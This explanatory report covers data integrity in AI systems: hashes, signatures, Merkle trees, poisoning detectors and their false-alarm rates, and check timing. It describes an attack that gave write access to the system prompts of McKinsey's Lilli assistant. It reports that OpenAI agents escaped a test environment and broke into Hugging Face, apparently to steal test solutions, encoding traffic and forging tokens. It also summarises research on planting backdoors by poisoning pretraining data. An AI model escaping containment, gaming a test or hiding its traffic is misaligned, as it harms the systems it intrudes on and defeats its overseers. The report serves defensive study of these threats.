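# Data integrity in AI systems under cyberattack, and automatic checks fast enough to protect it

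## What data integrity means in an AI system, and how it is checked

Data has integrity when it is what it should be. Integrity is a goal of computer security, along with confidentiality (keeping data secret) and availability (keeping systems running). An AI system depends on integrity more than most software does, because its model learns its behavior from data instead of having programmers write it line by line. Once in service, the model also acts on whatever data reaches it. Someone who can change either the training data or the incoming data can change what the system does, often without causing an error message or a crash.

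Defenders use automatic checks to detect corrupted data. A check helps only if it can detect the kind of corruption that has happened and does so before the system acts on the data. AI systems act quickly, so many checks have to run at machine speed, meaning fast enough to run and act without waiting for a person. Depending on the check, this can take anywhere from microseconds to minutes.

### The narrow sense and the wide sense

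The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary of official security terms, which first defines *data integrity* as "the property that data has not been altered in an unauthorized manner". This definition covers data in storage, during processing and in transit. Another definition in the same entry adds accidental change and loss, so under that one a failing disk can breach integrity just as an intruder can.

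Data integrity concerns whether data values stay constant, not the information they represent or whether their source can be trusted, according to a note from an industrial control standard that appears in the drilling industry's glossary (IADC Lexicon, *Data Integrity*). If a broken thermometer reports 20 degrees inside a furnace at 900, and the number 20 reaches the controller unchanged, the data has integrity in this narrow sense.

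In *The Age of Integrity*, security technologist Bruce Schneier describes a wider sense of data integrity alongside the narrow one, in which data must be correct and accurate from collection to deletion, through every use and transformation. In this sense, a system that cannot guarantee the accuracy of its data is in breach even if nobody has manipulated anything. Schneier counts most attacks on AI systems as integrity attacks, including small stickers on a road sign that fool a self-driving car. The car misreads the sign even though its camera recorded it accurately.

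A companion essay on Schneier's site, *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, divides the wide sense into input, processing, storage and contextual integrity. The Boeing 737 MAX crash of 2018 appears there as an input failure: faulty sensor data led an automatic system to push the nose down again and again. The storage example is a corrupted database file that forced the US aviation regulator to halt all departing flights in 2023. (Contextual integrity is about using data only as people expect, which is closer to privacy than to corruption.)

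*AI Data Security* (2025) combines both senses of integrity in a single definition. The US National Security Agency issued this guidance in May 2025 with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The definition, borrowed from a US intelligence lexicon, describes integrity as "the degree to which data can be trusted" based on its origin, its history and how well it fits the rules for related data. For data in transit, the definition is narrower and covers the degree to which it can be verified that no person or machine has changed the data unexpectedly. Whether a file has changed since Tuesday has a yes-or-no answer if someone kept a record on Tuesday, but whether its contents deserve trust is usually a matter of degree, so the available checks for the two questions differ.

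### What an attacker can corrupt

"Data" in an AI system covers a good deal more than the training set.

| Data | What the system uses it for | What corrupting it does |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Examples from which the model learns | Lowers accuracy in general, causes errors on a few chosen inputs, or plants a backdoor (hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) |
| Fine-tuning data and human feedback | Adjusting a model after its main training | Brings in the same faults late, sometimes through outside contributors |
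| Model file | Storing the weights, the numbers a model has learned | Replaces the model with another, or with an altered copy |
| Weights in memory | Computing each answer | Changes outputs while the file on disk stays correct |
| Prompts | Telling the model what to do | Makes the model follow someone else's instructions |
| Document store | Texts the system looks up before answering | Produces false answers, or smuggles in instructions |
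| Agent memory | Notes an agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) keeps between tasks | Lets one planted note affect many later tasks |
| Sensor readings | Representing the physical world | Leads to a sensible decision about a situation that does not exist |
| Logs | Recording what happened | Hides the attack and misleads whoever investigates it |

The rows of the table can overlap. For example, a false sensor reading can become training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, describes how this can happen in industrial plants. Operators often retrain the detectors that guard a plant on data from its own operation, because the normal signals shift over the years. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that a real attack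 later goes unnoticed. NSA and its partners say that user feedback and any other new data that flows back into a model need the same protection as the original training set.

### Tampering and poisoning

Tampering is an unauthorized change to data after the system has accepted it. Poisoning means getting harmful data accepted as if it were legitimate.

In the narrow sense, data has integrity if it has not changed since it arrived, and a hash can check this. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if any bit of the data changes. To detect tampering, a defender computes the hash when the data arrives, computes it again before use and compares the two values. The values also match if the data was already poisoned when it arrived, so this check cannot detect a poisoned document that sits in a training set exactly as the attacker wrote it.

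NIST's glossary entry *Integrity authentication* likewise describes a process that gives assurance that nobody has modified data since someone created a code or signature for it. The process gives no assurance about the data before that point.

A hash can reveal tampering only if the data changed after the hash was computed. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace the content it serves. NSA and its partners advise the publisher of such a list to attach a hash to every item, so that anyone who downloads the content can detect the replacement and discard it. Wikipedia is harder to protect because it publishes snapshots at known times, and an attacker can edit a page shortly before one. The snapshot then includes the bad edit from the start, so checking its hash won't reveal the problem. For this case, the agencies recommend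 randomizing the order in which the snapshot copies pages, or holding edits back long enough for someone to review them.

### Hashes, codes, signatures and manifests

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input, from a five-letter word to a file of many gigabytes, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit in the usual text encoding, begins 185f8db3. Nobody has found a practical way to build two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so in practice two files with the same hash are identical.

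A hash alone may not reveal tampering, because an intruder who can rewrite a file can usually compute the new version's hash and, if the old hash is stored in the same folder, overwrite it. The reference hash therefore has to be stored where the intruder cannot write, or be protected with a secret key the intruder does not have.

A message authentication code relies on a secret key shared by sender and receiver. The sender computes a short code from the key and the data, and the receiver repeats the computation and checks that the codes match. An intruder without the key cannot produce the right code for altered data. The method is quick and suits two machines that constantly exchange data, such as a sensor and its controller. But anyone who can check a code can also forge one, because both require the same key. A company that publishes a model to a million users therefore cannot safely give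 them all its key.

Digital signatures remove that difficulty by using two keys instead of one. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data, not that the data is true or safe. If malicious code is added to software before it is signed, the signature covers that code too. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, according to *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, intruders compromised the process that packaged the company's software, and their code went out to 18,000 customers and stayed undetected for 14 months.

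Real systems consist of many files, so publishers sign a manifest that lists the expected hash of each file. One signature then protects the whole collection, and the checker can also detect missing or extra files, which it could not do with separate hashes. However, an old manifest's signature remains valid, so an attacker can restore last year's flawed model along with its manifest, and every comparison will succeed unless the manifest also has a version number or expiry date that the checker enforces.

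### A small Merkle tree

Checking a file against an ordinary hash requires reading all of it, which is wasteful if the system needs only a small part of a very large file. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, lets the system verify one part without reading the rest.

A toy version shows the mechanism. Take a file of four blocks with the contents 12, 45, 30 and 81. As a stand-in for a real hash function, multiply each block by 7, add 3 and keep the last two digits. To combine two neighboring hashes, take 3 times the left one plus 5 times the right one, and again keep the last two digits. (This function would be worthless for security, but anyone can redo it on paper.)

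```
              98              root
           /      \
         51        89         hashes of pairs
        /  \      /  \
      87    18  13    70      hashes of blocks
      |     |   |     |
      12    45  30    81      blocks
```

The publisher signs only the root, 98. Suppose a system uses only the third block, 30. To check that block, it needs two hashes from the tree: 70, the hash of the neighboring block, and 51, the hash of the left-hand pair. It computes 13 from 30, then 89 from 13 and 70, and finally 98 from 51 and 89, which matches the signed root.

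If an attacker has changed the block to 31, the same steps give 20, then 10, then 3. The final value should be 98, so the system rejects the block. The two helper hashes can come from an untrusted source, because with a real hash function nobody can find false helpers that lead back to the signed root.

The saving grows with the file because each doubling of the number of blocks adds only one helper hash. Checking one block in a file of about a million takes 20 helper hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Because the system can check each block as it loads, the tree is well suited to inline checks, which data must pass before use.

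### Statistical detection

None of this helps against data that was already harmful when it arrived. There is no good copy to compare it with, so defenders look for items that are unlike the rest or have a suspicious effect. Vassilev and colleagues describe several such methods. One removes a training example if adding it makes the model less accurate, others search for outliers, and others group similar examples and inspect the odd groups. These methods work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data than when the poisoned examples are few and inconspicuous. They write that finding poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". Waiting until after training doesn't make detection easier, because poisoned examples can bias a model without leaving obvious signs in the finished system, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*.

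A statistical detector typically gives each item a score and flags those above a threshold the operator chooses. The detection rate is the share of corrupted items that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so one means little without the other. For example, a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, but its false alarm rate is also 100%.

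Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all possible thresholds in one figure, the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But an operator has to run the detector at one threshold, so *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads), includes the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate of 1%. The paper acknowledges that its comparison is generous, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same harmless texts they then tested on, whereas a working system must choose one in advance. A threshold chosen in advance can miss its target. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one neural detector was set to catch 80% of attacks but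 caught 68% on the test data.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a system takes in 1,000,000 documents a day, of which 10 are poisoned, and runs them through a filter with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. That sounds like a good filter. On an average day it does this:

| | Poisoned | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 9,999.9 | 10,009.4 |
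| Not flagged | 0.5 | 989,990.1 | 989,990.6 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Of roughly 10,000 alarms, 9 or 10 are real, or about one in a thousand. In general, if *p* is the share of items that are poisoned, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Raising the detection rate, *d*, barely helps, because even at 100% only 10 of the filter's 10,010 alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate, *f*, has to fall to about one per 105,000 sound documents, roughly a thousand times lower than the 1% in the example. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch computer networks for intruders, and concluded that their limiting factor is the false alarm rate. In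 the abstract of the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson warns that the necessary rate may be unattainable in some cases.

A second filter can help. If it has the same two rates and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, it leaves about 9 real cases among 109 alarms. But independence is a strong assumption, because two filters trained on similar examples will probably wrongly flag the same harmless documents.

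Recent detectors also lose precision as malicious text becomes rarer. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates the precision of prompt-injection detectors, at tuned thresholds, for different mixtures of harmless and malicious text. The better of two detectors had a precision of 0.893 with 90 harmless texts to every 10 malicious ones, 0.431 at 99 to 1, and 0.070 at 999 to 1. Those figures imply a detection rate about 75 times the false alarm rate, compared with 95 times for the filter in the worked example, so the example is, if anything, slightly optimistic.

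A detector's precision also depends on the kind of harmless data it is tested on. One detector of hijacked agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of runs it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 0.076. The precision was 0.117 against plainly benign runs alone and 0.039 against "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. A result in *PIDS-Bench* may help explain this confusion. In a simple detector that weighs individual words, "tool", "internal", "system" and "guidelines", which are all common in ordinary office documents, were among the words that counted most strongly toward an alarm.

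The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after each alarm. If a person spends one minute on each of the 10,000 alarms, the work takes about 167 hours a day, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If the system silently discards every flagged document from a training set, it removes nearly all the poison but also loses 1% of its sound material. That may be an acceptable loss, though less so if the discarded 1% contains most of the writing on some subject. If an agent halts at every alarm, each false alarm interrupts its work.

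Hash comparisons produce almost no false alarms, however rare tampering is, because an unchanged file always gives the same hash. Most of the false alarms that do occur come from housekeeping errors, such as when someone makes a legitimate change to a file but forgets to update the manifest.

### What the joint guidance asks for

NSA and its partners list ten practices, and the first four bear most directly on integrity:

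- Use reliable sources and record where data came from, in a signed ledger that allows additions but no silent edits.
- Verify hashes in storage and in transit.
- Sign the original data, and have whoever makes a later revision sign that revision, using signature methods that should withstand quantum computers.
- Process the data on trusted infrastructure, including secure enclaves that isolate sensitive computations.

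The other six cover access controls, encryption, certified storage devices, privacy techniques, secure deletion and continuing risk assessment. Much of this protects secrecy more than correctness, although access controls do keep out some people who would tamper with the data.

The agencies advise downloaders to check each item's hash on arrival and discard any item that fails. Publishers of web datasets should also run a periodic check on data already in use, fetching the listed data again to look for changes. Before a training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails. To counter poisoned data, they recommend anomaly detection before training and cleaning the data before every process that adjusts the model. Data crawled from the open web has no trusted original to hash, so they suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many separate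 sites, because an attacker would then have to corrupt many of them.

The agencies also offer a rule of thumb for telling an attack from data drift, the natural change of incoming data over time. They say gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but a patient attacker can make each change small enough to pass for drift.

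The guidance doesn't set a required detection rate, a limit on false alarms or a time limit for any check. The agencies call the filtering of malicious training data "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical, for now, to prescribe precise methods, but they ask model providers for evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. They write that how often to check a model's data for changes depends on the system and its use. The closest they come to a deadline is for healthcare, where they recommend continuous monitoring so that operators catch drift before it affects a patient.

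## How fast attackers can alter data, and how fast a check must be

The guidance from NSA and its partners does not specify how quickly a check must report. The required speed depends partly on how long an intruder needs to reach the data, but more on how often the system uses the data after someone has changed it. An incident at the consulting firm McKinsey in early 2026 provides figures for both.

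### The case of McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an AI assistant that McKinsey built for its staff of more than 43,000. They use it to ask questions, analyze documents and search the firm's research, and it handles over 500,000 prompts a month. On February 28, 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, pointed an AI agent at Lilli without giving the agent a password or any inside knowledge.

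According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where other programs can send requests to Lilli. Twenty-two required no login, and one of those had a SQL injection flaw, so text in a request could run as a database command. Scanners usually look for this flaw in the values a user submits, but here it was in the field names. CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the run cost $20 in model usage, and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

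Most of CodeWall's list concerns secrecy: 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The write access matters more for integrity, because McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the same database. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a model receives with each user's question. Lilli's prompts governed how it answered, how it cited sources and what it refused to do. An attacker could have replaced them with one database command and changed the assistant's behavior for every user, without a new software release that might have attracted attention.

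CodeWall did not alter any prompts. It describes its testing as "verification-only" and writes that an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts". Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) also treats the alteration as hypothetical, but refers to 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall reports 95 "configs", which include model settings as well as prompts, so the number of prompts an attacker could have rewritten is uncertain.

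CodeWall emailed McKinsey on March 1, and McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints on March 2. In a statement on March 11, McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party" had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey did not say whether the agent had been able to write to the database or whether anyone had checked the prompts for changes.

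Nobody independent has publicly verified how far the agent got. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, considers the flaw credible, partly because McKinsey acknowledged it. But CodeWall published no working demonstration, hashes or screenshots, and readers can't tell whether the large totals count records the agent retrieved or only rows it inferred existed. Kiledjian also questions the two-hour figure, since extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow, and considers CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail" too absolute, because some organizations log database changes and keep old versions of their settings.

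*Incident 1412* in the AI Incident Database describes the case as an allegation and lists only one report, CodeWall's own. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before publication, which would support CodeWall's account, but he is the only source for that too.

It is also unclear whether anyone else found the flaw during those two years. Kiledjian points out that the nine days between discovery and publication were a short time to establish that nobody had. Closing the endpoints would not have restored a prompt that someone had already changed. To rule out such a change, McKinsey would have had to compare the prompts with a trusted copy.

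### How fast intruders move

The most widely quoted measure of an attacker's speed is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another machine on the network. In its annual threat report, CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The figures come from intrusions its own staff observed, and the company sells products that detect intruders, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures.

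Breakout is also different from altering data, because an intruder may change data without leaving the first machine, or move through a whole network without changing any. CodeWall's agent reached the database directly from the internet, so it had no need to break out. A closer measure is CrowdStrike's figure for one intrusion, in which data theft began within four minutes of entry. An intruder who can copy data that soon can often change it just as soon, if the stolen account has write permission.

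Later figures, from 2026, come from intrusions in which AI agents did much of the work. On May 10, the security company Sysdig recorded one that went from entry to the theft of an internal database in under an hour, according to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attacker whose agents did work that would normally take human operators around two weeks. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* gives the time in its title. These are single cases that security vendors chose to publicize, so they show what is possible better than what is typical.

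Some attackers already target AI models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Sysdig had discovered ransomware that sought out trained models on company networks, because these models are expensive to train and may have no backup. Ransomware usually makes files unusable and comes with a demand for money, so the victim soon knows about the attack. A subtle change to a model or a prompt might go unnoticed for much longer.

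None of these figures measures how long it takes to change data once an intruder can reach it. A database command can make such a change, replacing one short text, usually in a fraction of a second. In the Lilli case, the two hours went into finding the way in.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Detailed timings from a victim rather than a security vendor are available for a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws when its agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face's technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the report's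 summary.

The busiest day was Saturday, July 11, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents gained full control of one machine at 19:53 that evening, and less than three hours later, at 22:43, a stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several internal clusters (groups of machines that run as one system). They were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

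Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). The company also said it had verified that its own software images and packages were clean. The July 27 report was firmer, stating that the agents had accessed five customer datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, and that "no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected".

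The evidence against tampering is strongest for the software, since noze reports that the published images and packages matched their expected hashes. A finding of "no evidence of tampering" is weaker than a hash match because it depends on how thoroughly someone looked. The agents had obtained permission to write to some of Hugging Face's source code, but the company's review found no unauthorized changes there. The review also found that the agents had read an internal database without writing to it, though *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that this finding covers only the machines Hugging Face examined. When noze wrote, no outside investigator had confirmed the company's findings.

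The agents did add data to the site. They uploaded malicious datasets to get in and used other datasets to pass messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hashes of the existing files would not reveal these additions, but a manifest of expected files could.

The agents seem to have left existing models alone because changing them would not have helped with the test. A second Fortune article (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An intruder with the same access but a different aim might have changed the models.

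Even a fast check can leave an intruder plenty of time if nobody acts on the result. Several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools produced signals during the intrusion, but the alerts were not given enough priority or connected in time. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from when data is corrupted until the system stops using it. For a periodic check, the window depends on the interval *D* between the starts of consecutive checks, the time *v* a check takes to reach a verdict, and the time *r* from the verdict until the system stops using the data.

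Suppose that a check examines the data as it was when the check started. In the worst case, an attacker changes the data just after that moment. The current check misses the change, so a whole interval *D* passes before the next one starts. That check takes *v*, and the response takes *r*. If the change is equally likely to happen at any point in the interval, the average wait for the next check is half of *D*. So:

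- worst case = *D* + *v* + *r*
- average = *D*/2 + *v* + *r*

How much harm this does depends on how often the system uses the data in the meantime. If 500,000 prompts a month arrive evenly over 30 days, Lilli handles about 11.6 a minute. The next table shows how many prompts it would answer with altered instructions before a check started. The counts leave out *v* and *r*, which would add to them. The intervals are illustrative, because McKinsey has not published how often it checks its prompts, if it does.

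| Interval between checks | Prompts answered, worst case | Prompts answered, average |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 16,700 | 8,300 |
| One hour | 690 | 350 |
| Five minutes | 58 | 29 |
| One minute | 12 | 6 |

Real use is less evenly spread over time. If consultants sent all 500,000 prompts during 22 ten-hour working days, the rate would be about 38 a minute, and a five-minute check could let through 189 prompts instead of 58.

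As checks become more frequent, response time soon matters more than the interval between them. Suppose a check runs every five minutes, finishes almost at once and alerts a person, who needs 30 minutes to read the alert and switch the assistant off. The worst-case delay is 35 minutes, or about 405 prompts at the even rate. Checking every minute would reduce this only to 31 minutes, or about 359 prompts. If software switched the assistant off within a second, the five-minute check would let through about 58 prompts at worst. This is a reason to automate the response as well as the check, although automatic shutdown has drawbacks.

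The formula does not include the intruder's speed. A changed prompt would have affected the same number of answers afterward whether CodeWall's agent needed two hours or two weeks to get in. A breakout time of 29 minutes is therefore a poor guide to how often a company should check its data. It is more useful for estimating how soon someone must notice the intrusion to prevent the change altogether.

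Speed does matter, however, if the intruder can also tamper with the check. If the check runs daily, an intruder who changes a prompt may have up to 24 hours to replace the stored reference hashes or disable the checking program. The agents at Hugging Face went from access to one machine to administrator rights over several clusters in less than three hours. They also found a key for signing identity tokens and used it to make valid tokens. Checking more often is therefore no substitute for keeping the reference hashes and signing keys out of the intruder's reach.

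The formula also assumes that the check always detects the change. That is reasonable for a comparison with a sound reference hash, but not for a statistical detector. If each round has an independent chance *d* of detecting the change, the average wait grows by *D*(1 − *d*)/*d*. With a five-minute interval and a detection rate of 50%, the average wait before the successful check is 7.5 minutes instead of 2.5. Even this is optimistic, because a detector that examines the same data twice in the same way will usually return the same result, so a change it misses the first time may never be detected.

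An attacker can also restore the original data before the next check. If someone who knows the schedule changes a prompt right after a daily check and restores it ten minutes later, Lilli will have answered about 116 prompts from users in that time, and the next check will find nothing wrong. A daily check at an unpredictable time would have only a 0.7% chance (10 minutes out of 1,440) of falling within those ten minutes. A check every five minutes would find the altered prompt before it was restored.

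### Periodic and inline checks

An inline check runs before every use, so the calculation no longer depends on the interval between checks. If the check can detect a change, the system answers no prompts with the altered instructions, no matter when the change happened or how long it lasted.

The drawback is that every use has to wait for the check, so *v* becomes a delay for the user. For a system prompt, this delay is tiny. A prompt of 10,000 characters takes up about 10 kilobytes, and a processor that computes SHA-256 hashes at 500 megabytes a second, which is not unusual, can hash it in 20 microseconds. Checking all 500,000 prompts in a month takes 10 seconds of computing. An assistant that takes several seconds to write an answer would not be noticeably slower.

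Hashing a model's weights before every answer would take too long. At 500 megabytes a second, hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes 200 seconds. The system can check the file once as it loads, but it then needs periodic checks or a faster inline test to detect later changes in memory.

An inline check must also cover the copy that the system uses. If a program verifies a prompt in the database and then reads it again to send it to the model, an attacker can change it between the two reads. The program should read the prompt once, verify that copy and send it to the model.

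By the time a periodic check fails, the system has already acted. Unless a reliable log shows when the data changed, every answer Lilli gave since the last successful check is suspect, including those from before the change. For a research assistant, this may mean warning a few dozen consultants. The risk is more serious for an agent that sends payments or deletes files, because its first wrong action may be impossible to undo. Periodic checks suit large datasets whose misuse can be corrected later, while data that directly controls irreversible actions needs an inline check.

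### The objection that speed is itself a weakness

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* argues that a fast decision loop gives an AI agent no advantage if an adversary supplies what the agent observes, which challenges the assumption made so far that a faster check is better. The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of decision-making that US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots. A pilot who completes the loop faster than the enemy can act on current information while the enemy is still reacting to an earlier situation. AI agents run through a similar loop, but they take their observations from web pages, documents and tools that an adversary may control.

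It also argues that speed can do harm, because a faster loop leaves less time for verification: "Millisecond decisions result in millisecond compromises." The result is a trilemma in which a system can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A smart and secure system has to check everything slowly, since AI itself cannot be trusted to do the checking.

The first argument is weak when applied to tampering. In the Lilli scenario, the attacker changes a prompt that McKinsey wrote, but McKinsey can keep a hash of the original that the attacker does not control. An inline check against that hash would stop the altered prompt before its first use, and a periodic check would stop it sooner if the check ran more often.

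The argument is much stronger when the attacker creates the harmful data, as with a web page that contains hidden instructions. A hash comparison cannot detect such poisoning, whether it runs inline or every five minutes. A statistical filter may recognize the instructions, but running it faster does not raise its detection rate.

The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets they had taken. Investigators recovered four times as many after they reproduced the encoding key. The evidence was already in the logs, but scanning them more often in the same way would not have revealed it.

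The second argument, that faster loops leave less time to verify, applies fully to periodic checks. These checks run alongside the loop without pausing it, so a faster agent takes more actions between checks. In a five-minute interval, an agent that acts once a second can take 300 actions, and one that acts ten times a second can take 3,000. To keep the number of unchecked actions constant as the agent gets faster, the operator has to shorten the whole exposure window, including response time.

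An inline check makes the loop wait, so there is always time to verify, but this may slow the agent. If an agent needs one second per step, a 20-microsecond hash comparison adds 0.002% to that time. If a second model has to read every incoming page and also takes a second, the agent runs at half its speed. The trilemma therefore constrains the judging of new content but hardly affects checks on data that already has a trusted hash.

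The claim that AI cannot be used for checking is probably too strong as well. Hugging Face says that language models sorting its security alerts helped reveal the intrusion, and that other models then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the agents had been inside for about two and a half days before the company cut off their access, so the models sped up the investigation but did not lead to an immediate response.

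## Poisoned training data

McKinsey wrote Lilli's prompts itself, so it could have kept a trusted copy to compare them with. Developers of large models rarely have a trusted copy of their training data, because much of it comes from strangers on the web and there is far too much for anyone to read.

### Two ways into a web dataset

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could get harmful examples into a training set, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could do this in practice.

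An attacker can poison training data by taking over expired domains that a published list of images still points to. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the downloader get different content from the same address. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% (roughly 40,000) of the about 400 million captioned images listed in LAION-400M.

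To find out whether people still downloaded images from such lists long after publication, the researchers bought expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set. In 60% of cases, a model trained on that copy mislabeled a chosen image as the researchers intended.

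The other way, frontrunning, is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot. Wikipedia copies its English articles twice a month in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but about a third of the edits they reverse have been up for more than an hour. The researchers estimated that a well-timed edit could get into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, and for a median of 8.2% in other languages. They did not test this with real edits, and they acknowledge that blocked accounts and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker below those figures.

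They also searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them, and found none.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is a lot of text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amount needed does grow with the dataset in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team worked at the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center.

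Researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (learned weights) from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The goal was a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and write normally otherwise.

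The researchers measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. They gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the output. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

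The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results undercut a suggestion that NSA and its partners had made five months earlier, to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Clean data may still help if the model trains on it after the poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German and then continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

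The team chose gibberish, a crude behavior, partly because it is easy to measure in a model that has had no further training. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Nor did they test whether subtler behavior, such as an agent taking a harmful action only in certain situations, needs more documents. They also added the poisoned documents to the training set without any filtering, and a filter might well catch documents that end in hundreds of random tokens.

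### What work from 2026 adds

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addresses both of the untested questions. The researchers poisoned the pretraining data of models that then went through clean post-training to become command-line agents. One way of writing the poison produced a backdoor that survived post-training in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, while another produced a much weaker one. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models showed the planted behavior in at most 0.06% of outputs, so ordinary testing would probably miss it. But the poisoning rate was 0.1%, hundreds of times the share in the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough to plant such a backdoor.

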